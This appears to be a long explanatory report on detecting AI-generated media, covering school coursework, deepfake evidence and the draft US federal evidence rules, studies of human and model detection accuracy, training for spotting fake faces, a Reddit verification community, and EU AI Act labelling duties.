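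English schools still rely on teachers to notice AI-written coursework. In March 2026 the exams regulator, Ofqual, gave school leaders this message for their staff in its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026): “You know your students. If something doesn’t sound like them, question it.” In 2025, 1,125 penalties resulted in a student losing a whole GCSE or A level, though that figure covers every kind of rule-breaking.

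None of the experiments on teachers and lecturers tested whether they can recognise a change in the writing of a student they know, so Ofqual's advice may work better than those results suggest. Ofqual also advises teachers who have doubts to ask the student to explain the ideas and describe how they did the work. A student who understood nothing will struggle to do this, however convincing the essay was, and an honest student can respond before the suspicion becomes a formal charge.

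## Synthetic evidence in court

In a US federal trial, a party normally has to offer some proof that a photograph, recording or document is genuine before showing it to the jury. The other side can question whoever vouches for it, much as Ofqual advises questioning a student about a suspicious essay. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern this process, date from 1975, when few people could have faked a convincing recording.

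### What Rule 901 requires

Rule 901 sets a low standard for authentication. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A judge who doubts the item can still admit it, and jurors then decide whether to believe it.

Rule 901 gives examples of sufficient proof of authenticity. A witness who knows the facts can testify that a video shows what happened. Someone who has heard a person speak, even just once over the telephone, can identify that person's voice on a recording. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers, need no witness to authenticate them.

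According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client note *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), Rule 901 is based on the assumption that an item carries “observable indicators of authenticity”. This assumption looks weakest for voices, since listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment usually matched a cloned voice to the person it copied. A witness who says “that is my brother's voice” may be honest and right about the resemblance, so cross-examination would expose little. Recognising a room also proves little, because a forger can start from a real photograph of it. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed an amendment to the rule, warns that metadata checks may also fail to reveal AI manipulation.

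### The deepfakes in *Mendones*

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, self-represented plaintiffs asked a California court to decide their case without a trial and filed videos as witness testimony. Two of the videos appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that both were deepfakes.

She noticed that the speaker was monotone, did not pause where people usually pause, and had mouth movements that did not match the words. The footage also looped, according to EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence. The plaintiffs had filed another video of Haas that looked real, in which the accent, pace and gestures were quite different. In a picture from a doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background.

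Other clues did not depend on how the videos looked. At a hearing in June 2025, one plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, said some of the witnesses were dead or she could not reach them. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that Mendones tried to blame Haas for one of the videos. The video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running 2010s software, but Apple's own generative AI features require a far newer phone.

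On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which ends a case as a punishment. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-generated, and she refused that November, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*. (Despite that headline, the plaintiffs were representing themselves, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* makes clear.)

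The case does not show how many fakes other judges have missed. Judges catch the crude fakes, so there could be a handful of others in the courts or hundreds. Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts federal evidence rules, called the video “one of the worst deepfakes ever” in a 2026 memo for the committee. Kolakowski also had a genuine-looking recording of the same witness for comparison, which makes detection easier. She remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked “the time, funding, or technical expertise” to check them. Scarfe and colleagues could measure what markers missed at Reading because they had planted the AI-written exam answers themselves, and nobody seems to have tried that in a court.

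### How well people judge evidence

Most tests of synthetic pictures use faces or general scenes, but a lawsuit or insurance claim is more likely to depend on a photograph of a dented car. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in such disputes, in ten categories including car damage, spoiled food, defective clothing, parcel deliveries and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every description. The researchers did not pick out the best of the resulting 1,200 fakes.

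Researchers recruited 136 adults online, with no special training required. Each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures, knowing that some might be AI-generated. Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the fakes as real and rejected 35.8% of the real photographs as fake. The researchers gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

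| Generator | Fakes identified by people | People's d′ | Fakes identified by the four models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.68 | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.39 | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 | 5.9% |

Participants in Tan and colleagues' study could tell even the best fakes from real photographs slightly better than chance, according to d′ values calculated here from the study's percentages. Tan and colleagues describe the results on the two hardest generators as no better than chance because they are close to 50%. But participants rejected 35.8% of real photographs, so the chance score for these fakes is 35.8%. This slight ability would not help a court much, because on an even mix of real photographs and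 pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, participants would have been right only about 56% of the time, and a forger has good reason to choose a generator like that one.

Participants did worst on real receipts, calling 51.3% of them fake, often because of creases or crooked text that are normal on thin paper. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures.

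The AI models made the opposite kind of error. None of them called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes. A judge could therefore give some weight to a model's answer of "synthetic", although with only 200 real photographs the true rate of false alarms could still be about 1%. An answer of "real" would be weak evidence. Three specialised detectors did worse, and the best of them caught 9.2% of the fakes. Two of the three date from 2020 and 2023, so this was not a test of the best software available.

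The participants were not jurors. Nearly all of their written comments were in Chinese, and they saw the pictures without any testimony or case file. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarizes a test of 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, on 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. These adults did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training gave no advantage. They were too ready to believe synthetic images and audio and to reject genuine video and text.

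Tan and colleagues found that people who felt certain were right 82% of the time, but Wang and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The difference may arise because Tan and colleagues included generators whose fakes were easy to spot, so people could be certain and correct. If so, a juror's confidence will be least useful for judging a good fake.

### Genuine evidence called fake

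Participants in Tan and colleagues' study had heard that fakes might be present, and they rejected more than a third of the real photographs. A lawyer who suggests that a video is a deepfake puts jurors in roughly the same position, so the suggestion can help the lawyer's case even when it is false.

In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino after an altercation with its security staff claimed that the casino's footage and the police body-camera footage contained deepfaked speech, with words he had never said. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add anything to its recordings, a forensic analyst for the casino's owner found the files authentic, and the judge watched the footage and saw no sign of alteration. The claim failed, but answering it took other people a good deal of work.

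Lawyers were claiming that their opponents' videos were fake before generative AI was common. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were “manufactured”. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), Canadian judges now have guidance on the “deepfake defence” that advises them neither to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

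### The draft federal rules

The US committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023. Capra (2024) argued that a bare claim that something might be a deepfake has to be “a nonevent”, and the committee built that principle into its draft Rule 901(c). As the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) set it out in May, the draft has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
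2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a woman testifies that she recognises her attacker in a video, and the accused man's expert finds signs that AI generated it. Under the current Rule 901, the judge will usually admit the video, because a reasonable jury could believe the woman. The draft would instead require the judge to weigh her evidence against the expert's and exclude the video unless it was probably genuine. In its note, the committee says that a witness's knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording.

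Under the draft, somebody must still suspect the item and find evidence against it. People who appear in a fake usually know that the event never happened, but an insurer looking at a photograph of a dented car does not. Wang and colleagues propose an easier first step, in which a party would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion. Courts would then routinely consider technical screening and the item's history. This would probably catch more fakes, but it would also encourage false claims of fakery, since the jolt in the casino's video might well count as a specific basis.

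Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, such as a facial-recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. An expert who testifies must use reliable methods, but a party might avoid that requirement by offering a machine's output without an expert. The proposed rule would apply the same standards to the output, and the 2026 revision would normally require an expert to explain it. The rule would not stop deepfakes, because someone offering one does not admit that AI made it. Under the rule, a party who wanted to show jurors a detector's score would have to prove that the detector was reliable.

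### Two state courts

States have their own evidence rules, and the highest courts of two states took different approaches in 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 in February that a family court should not have admitted videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real home, but the majority called this kind of match "a more suspect form of authentication" now that forgers can build on real footage. It also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. The dissenters objected that anyone could now get a video excluded by claiming, without evidence, that it was a deepfake.

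In October the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction in *State v. Amyda*. The victim had received a video of someone abusing her as she slept, and recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that this video was one. The court held that speculation was not enough to suppress the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

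The New York majority was right that matching details are weaker proof than they used to be, since a forger could copy a tattoo or a sofa. But its approach is hard on victims who have little evidence besides the video. Police in the Iowa case never found the device that recorded the abuse, so strictly requiring technical proof might have kept the video out.

### Whether new rules are needed

In May 2026 the committee decided that deepfakes did not justify an amendment for now, mainly because few courts had encountered them. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee kept Rule 901(c) in reserve and put off a decision on Rule 707.

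The broader case for the existing rules is that courts have always handled evidence that is easy to fake, including letters, photographs and spoken testimony. They ask who produced an item, who has held it since, and what else supports it, none of which requires skill at spotting fakes. In *Amyda*, the Iowa courts reached the result that draft Rule 901(c) would require, although they had no such rule. Sanctions like the one in *Mendones* may also deter forgers. However, Cheng (2026) notes in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* that people fear deepfakes partly because they are so widespread and easy to make, which was less true of earlier forgeries.

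The main objection to counting challenges is that the count leaves out every fake that nobody challenged. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* points out that even suspected fakes may leave no written ruling, because cases can end in guilty pleas, dismissals or oral decisions. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on audiovisual material an informant had fabricated. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The committee heard about the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and draft Rule 901(c) would not have helped unless the defendant had found evidence of the fabrication.

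The survey provides almost no evidence about undetected fakes, but it is better evidence about false claims of fakery, because a party has to make those openly. If only 15 judges had faced any deepfake challenge, baseless ones cannot yet be common in federal courts. Capra also argues that existing law leaves a gap, because an item can still reach the jury under the old, low standard even when real evidence supports the challenge. That seems the best reason to adopt Rule 901(c), and it does not depend on how many fakes there are.

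Even with a draft in reserve, the committee would have to publish it for comment and send it to the Supreme Court and Congress, which normally takes well over a year.

The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. OpenAI warned that month that courts may have no reliable way to identify deepfakes. But lawyers and judges have objected to the burden of new rules and disagreed about how to define AI. Officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

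## Public advice and training for spotting fakes

Unlike a judge, who can ask who recorded a video and wait for an answer, someone who gets a frightening phone call or sees a shocking clip usually has little time and nobody to question. Since about 2018, governments, universities and news organisations have offered advice for that situation. Most early advice described flaws to look for. Newer advice more often tells people to check with someone, though lists of flaws still circulate.

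### From blinking to passwords

In 2018 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu and colleagues at the University at Albany noticed that people in face-swap videos hardly blinked, because the software had learned from photographs and few people publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. News outlets reported this as a way to spot deepfakes, but it soon stopped working because a forger only had to add pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

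The MIT Media Lab's Detect Fakes website, where Groh and colleagues recruited most of the participants for their video experiments, listed signs to watch for, including shadows around the eyes, glare on glasses, moles, blinking and lip movements. It warned that no single sign gives a fake away. The list suits a swapped face but is little help with a generated picture of a bombed street.

Official advice began fairly early to include checks other than looking for flaws in the media itself. In March 2021 the FBI told companies to look for warped images, and for eyes with the same spacing and position across pictures, and also to find out who had posted an item and whether trusted outlets were covering the story. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told people not to trust a familiar voice asking for money, and to call the person back on a number they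 already had. That September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to set up ways to verify identity during live calls.

The FBI's public notice of December 2024 told families to agree on a secret word, and told anyone who received a suspicious call to hang up and call back on a number they had looked up. It also listed visible signs of fakes, such as distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and wrong shadows, though the list no longer included blinking. In a May 2025 warning about criminals impersonating senior US officials, the FBI repeated much of this advice but conceded that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

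Distorted hands, like blinking, have since become a less useful sign of a fake. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. Lists of such flaws may also fail because fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious ones, according to psychologist Amy Dawel in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. Even if a generator still gave one face in ten a strange earring, a fraudster would use one of the other nine. A viewer who has learned to check earrings may then take a picture without a strange one as proof that the person exists.

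A password or a call back works however good the fake is, but a family has to remember the password in a panic, and most requests that people receive come from outside the family. Checking can also be disruptive. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster that appeared online after a minor earthquake in December 2025. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Stopping them was right, since nobody could safely have relied on an opinion about the picture, but anyone with an image generator could cause the same delay again.

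Looking a story up online is a weaker check than calling someone. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which searching online to verify false stories could make people more likely to believe them. A search can turn up other pages repeating the claim, so the advice has to be to find a source that would know. A reader in a hurry may not distinguish that from simply searching.

### What five minutes of training changes

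Written checklists alone seem to help very little. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told some participants what flaws to expect in synthetic faces and reminded others of these flaws throughout the test. Neither group did significantly better than people who had no advice. Showing people examples works better, but they can catch more fakes either because their sensitivity (d′) improves or merely because they become more willing to answer "fake", which lowers the criterion (c).

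Gray and colleagues tested how well people could tell faces generated by StyleGAN3 from photographs in its training set. The participants were ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", who score far above average on face recognition tests. Some first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback. Others took the test without training.

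| Viewers | Fakes spotted, untrained → trained | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% → 51% | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |

Both groups caught at least 20 percentage points more fakes and lost their bias towards answering "real". The change in bias alone would have produced roughly half of the increase if d′ had not changed.

The average d′ and c imply that super-recognisers called about 37% of real faces fake both with and without training, so their remaining gain came from catching more fakes. Without training, ordinary viewers did worse than guessing, because they judged StyleGAN3's faces to be real more often than they did photographs. After training, they called about half of the synthetic faces and half of the real ones fake, so they no longer showed hyperrealism but did only about as well as guessing.

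Gray and colleagues also tested people on pairs of faces, which removes response bias and so gives a fairer estimate of what the lesson taught them. Training raised accuracy from 54% to 64% among super-recognisers and from 42% to 48% among ordinary viewers. Some of this gain may still come from taking more care, since trained participants spent nearly twice as long on each face when shown one at a time.

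Exceptional skill with faces gives only a limited advantage. In another study, super-recognisers scored 57%, about 7% better than motivated ordinary viewers, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*. Their results improved further when the researchers combined the answers of small groups.

### Training people on overall impressions

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (June 2026), Dawel, George and colleagues directed people's attention to six general qualities of a face rather than to flaws: symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Because generated faces tend towards the average, people rate them as more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

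Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes a training study in which 45 participants first judged whether a series of faces were real or synthetic. They then completed six blocks of 96 tasks, in which they learned whether each face was real and rated it on qualities such as symmetry. Nobody told them how to use the ratings. When they judged faces again, their average accuracy had nearly doubled, and the best of them made almost no mistakes.

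Accuracy can't double if it starts much above 50%, so if the figure covers real and synthetic faces together, participants must have started at or below chance. That fits Gray and colleagues' untrained viewers and helps explain why the improvement was so large. Dawel says that without training, people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a human face. Someone who notices a real difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it can improve a lot just by reversing the rule.

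The experiment does not clearly show why the method worked. All 45 people took the training, so no group saw the same 576 labelled faces without rating them. People may have learned mostly from seeing the labels. Outside the laboratory, the method may also lead people to mistake real faces for fakes, since some real people have symmetrical, attractive and forgettable faces, and many of them choose flattering profile photographs.

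News coverage turned the result into advice within hours. Macdonald (2026) reported it in *Scientific American* under the title *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*. But reading a list of six features is much more like reading the checklists that failed than like practicing on nearly 600 faces and being given the answers.

### The intelligence analysts

The most realistic test of professionals is the study of US intelligence analysts, in which 32 analysts made 2,544 judgements of varied pictures of people. The pictures were either real photographs or images made in 2024 with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, watched an expert's 30-minute presentation, and judged 40 more. The expert showed 50 generated pictures and seven real ones, and warned against relying on any single sign.

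The researchers report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%. They attribute most of the rise to real photographs, where accuracy improved 14.2 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points for generated pictures. The study's own estimates don't support that reading, which would make the training an unusual success, since earlier flaw-based courses had mostly made people more suspicious of real pictures.

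The researchers split the pictures into two sets. One group of analysts saw Set A before the presentation and Set B after, and the other saw them in the opposite order. The table gives each group's accuracy, calculated from the study's published regression.

| Pictures | Group 1, before → after | Group 2, before → after | Difference between the groups' gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
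| All | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | 9 points | about 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | 14 points | about 3 points |
| Generated | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | 4 points | about 8 points |

The reported 9 points is how much more Group 2 improved than Group 1. Both groups attended the presentation, so this difference does not measure its effect. It mostly reflects Set A being easier, since Group 2 moved from the harder set to Set A while Group 1 did the reverse. Averaging the two groups' gains cancels out the difference between the sets and gives an improvement of about five or six points, mainly from catching more generated pictures.

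The 0.36 rise in d′ comes from an analysis that averages the two groups, and it agrees with the smaller figures. The criterion there also moved slightly, though not reliably, towards answering "AI-generated". It would have moved the other way if the analysts had mainly become better at recognising real photographs.

The presentation helped and took only half an hour, but afterwards analysts still called about a third of real photographs AI-generated. If 1 picture in 20 were AI-generated and analysts answered at the same rates, about 12% of the pictures they flagged would be AI-generated, compared with 10% before the presentation.

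Afterwards, analysts who explained their answers mentioned anatomy, such as hands, less often and objects that could not work more often. One pointed out that chair seats don't usually float. At the start, the analysts had done about as well as members of the public had on a larger set of the same pictures, so their experience gave them no measurable advantage.

### Whether the gains last

There is no published test of whether the gains in these three studies last, although Dawel's team is working on one. Evidence from other studies is mildly encouraging. Gray and colleagues cite a course whose effect lasted at least 20 days, and Guo and colleagues found no significant decline after five months.

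Dawel told the University of Aberdeen, which has a researcher on the team, that it is not yet known whether the training works on faces from generators other than StyleGAN. A caption in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) identifies the faces as StyleGAN3's, which would make the generator about five years old when the paper came out. Gray and colleagues used the same generator. Even the analysts' pictures, from 2024, predate the generators whose images viewers in recent tests found hardest to spot.

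Lessons about flaws probably go out of date fastest. Gray and colleagues expect their own course to help less as generators leave fewer flaws, and they cite research on passport photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped people spot these blends when the pictures still had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when other researchers removed those traces and taught subtler ones, such as unusually smooth skin.

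Lessons about overall impressions may last longer, because the way generators learn pushes them towards average, polished faces. But a forger can ask for a plain, tired face in bad light. Either kind of training is most useful to someone who keeps meeting fakes from the same source, such as a moderator dealing with a single campaign, and who can update the lesson when the source changes.

### Judging together on Reddit

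Most people who want help with a suspicious picture ask other people. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, users post pictures and videos and argue about whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours, a program sums up the community's opinion and reveals the answer if the poster has supplied it. Elmas (2026) analysed a year of these discussions in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*.

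The community was right about 72.3% of the 285 posts that had both a community opinion and a known answer. Always answering "real" would have scored 58%. The community wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 synthetic ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. That score is respectable for items that people had chosen to be difficult, but only 37% of the posters who were testing the community ever supplied the answer, and they may not be typical.

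Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time. When exactly three gave reasons, the majority was right on only 9 of 20 posts, but with four or more it was right on 85% of 27 posts. The samples are small, but they suggest that the community does well when enough people look at a post that at least one of them knows something relevant.

About 70% of the reasons concerned how something looked or sounded. Only 3.9% of comments reported tracing an item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, compared with 20.6% of the program's summaries of whole discussions. Elmas takes this to mean that one good source can settle an argument. Part of the gap exists because most summaries came from discussions where the poster wanted to know the answer, while the rules of the guessing game forbid posting it.

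Source checks also tended to confirm that real items were authentic. Only about 32% of the comments that cited a source check concluded that the item was AI-generated, compared with 53% of all comments. Finding the original photographer can prove that a picture is real, whereas inspecting details such as fingers cannot.

Elmas expects the community's advantage to fade because its members are becoming more suspicious. The odds that they would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. They also caught more of the synthetic items, so overall accuracy did not fall significantly, although Elmas writes in the introduction that it declined. This looks like the change in Müller and Choong's listening game, where players became more likely to call any clip fake. Elmas also warns that a confident but false claim about a source could sway a discussion as easily as a true one. The paper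 recommends that platforms run an image search as soon as someone posts, instead of relying on better-educated users.

### Confidence and the cost of suspicion

People who are bad at spotting fakes often don't know it. The University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* describes a 2023 study in which the participants who most often mistook synthetic faces for real ones were also the most confident. Participants in two of the video experiments also overestimated their scores. Answers to a poll question such as YouGov's *How confident are you that you can tell* (2026), about advertisements made with AI, therefore show how well people think they can spot fakes, but are weak evidence of how well they can.

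Polls that ask people whether they have been fooled have a similar problem. *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a Scripps News and Talker Research poll taken before the US midterm elections. Voters who believed a fake and never learned the truth would have answered no, and some who answered yes may have mistaken an authentic advertisement for a fake.

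The figure does show that a large share of voters now expect to encounter convincing fakes, and politicians can exploit that expectation. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although news agencies had their own pictures and video of thousands of people there. In September 2025 he said that a video of objects falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after White House staff had explained it as maintenance work.

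*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then saw a made-up response in which the politician made this claim. The false denial raised support for the politician, even among people from the other party, and did so more than silence or an apology. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

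The result for video was reassuring in early 2024, when few people had seen a convincing generated scene. It may be less reassuring now that viewers are warier and have better reason to be. Public advice that teaches only doubt can make this worse, because a politician caught on camera can more easily call the footage fake when the audience suspects everything. Advice to check the source avoids this, because checking can also show that something is real. If a daughter seems to be calling for money, calling her back exposes an impostor but also confirms a real request, and tracing a clip to the journalist who filmed it stops the politician from credibly calling it fake.

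## Labelling laws that turn on what viewers would recognise

Viewers often don't have time to check a source, so several governments now require companies to disclose when something is synthetic. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its disclosure rules, in Article 50 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page), apply to "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, and "deployers", who use such systems professionally.

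| Duty | Who | Depends on what people perceive? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | Yes: no duty if it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark all synthetic output so that software can detect it | Providers | No | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | Yes: the item must falsely appear real | 2 August 2026 |
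| Disclose deepfakes in art, satire and fiction, less obtrusively | Deployers | Yes: the work must evidently be of that kind | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | No, but text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 also covers software that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits. Deepfakes made before August need no label, but AI text made before then needs one if someone publishes it later. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

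The extra time for existing systems ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make "realistic" intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, the ban does not cover crude fakes.

### When a chatbot's nature is obvious

Under the EU's AI Act, providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission interpreted those words in guidelines it approved on 20 July 2026. These replaced a draft from May and will be the main reference for national authorities, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said the guidelines would apply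 only after formal adoption in all EU languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page listed them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The final text, the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), interprets the exception very narrowly. The provider must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people it was not designed for. It must then assess how attentive and well informed an average member of that audience is, and expect less if the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities. The exception applies only if that person would have "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with a machine, and merely knowing that chatbots exist is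 not enough.

The guidelines treat these as obvious:

- coding assistants available only to professional developers;
- office assistants for trained staff who know they are using AI;
- diagnostic tools for trained health professionals;
- AI built into a home appliance and limited to running it;
- computer-controlled characters in single-player games, if their nature is clear to every player.

Helpdesk chatbots, lifelike robot pets and realistic avatars in virtual reality do not count as obviously AI. A provider also cannot rely on the exception for obvious cases if the general public can use its system and vulnerable people are among them.

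The Commission's narrow reading of the exemption goes further than the Act's own words. An observant and well-informed adult who opens ChatGPT knows what it is, so a literal reading would exempt it. The narrow reading is still sensible, because a needless notice adds only one line to the start of a conversation, while a missing one may leave somebody confiding in a machine they take for a person. It also has evidence behind it, since people in Jones and Bergen's Turing test often picked the wrong partner even though they knew that one of the two was a machine. The narrow reading will have a drawback if notices become so common that people stop reading them, which the guidelines call "banner blindness".

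### Marks that software reads

The duty to mark synthetic output applies whether or not the output looks real, so a cartoon needs a mark as much as a fake photograph does. The Act exempts standard editing, and the guidelines exempt source code and very short outputs such as single words. The marks may be invisible, but the guidelines require providers to offer a way of detecting them.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turned this duty into instructions that companies can sign up to. Its opening states that people find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic content from human work. No single marking method meets all the Act's requirements, so signatories generally use both signed metadata attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark,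 and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the EU's AI Board endorsed that view a day later, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and xAI are not on the list. The law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to prove compliance another way.

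Two features of the marking duty mean that viewers must often judge for themselves whether content is synthetic. Article 50 says people must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the guidelines take this to mean when somebody decides to check an item and opens a detection tool, so a person who suspects nothing won't learn from the mark that the item is synthetic. The duty also applies only to finished AI systems, so someone who publishes just an open-source model for others to build into a system has no duty to mark its output. A person who runs such a model at home may therefore produce unmarked pictures.

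### What counts as a deepfake

Deployers must label deepfakes visibly or audibly, and cannot rely on the provider's hidden marks. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble an existing person, creature, thing, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not cover text.

Under the guidelines, something counts as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, so a portrait of a person who never existed can be a deepfake. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might disagree, but it suits the purpose of the law, since a fraudster can deceive people with an invented face as well as with a real one. The guidelines exclude impossible scenes that could not mislead anyone, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice debating cheese in an advertisement.

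Photorealism makes an item more likely to be a deepfake, but context matters just as much. A film scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, because audiences don't expect film scenery to be genuine. A digital replica of a dead actor is a deepfake. So is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff, even if the executive approved every word, because the deployer's intentions make no difference.

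Under the guidelines, the test for chatbots is based on an average member of the audience, but the test for deepfakes is not. A deployer must consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see the item, especially children, older people and those who know little about AI. An item that would deceive these groups may meet the test. A video shown only to a website's subscribers can be judged by its effect on them.

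The EU's definition of a deepfake is close to the reverse of Meta's 2020 rule, under which a video was safe from removal if an average person would notice the editing. Many viewers mocked the fake surrender speech by Volodymyr Zelensky, but it would probably be a deepfake under the EU's definition because some viewers could have believed it. Which viewers a rule considers probably matters a good deal, since older people did much worse than younger ones at judging portraits on phones. Even the least convincing generator in Tan and colleagues' study of evidence photographs fooled people 7% of the time, after they had heard that some pictures might be fake.

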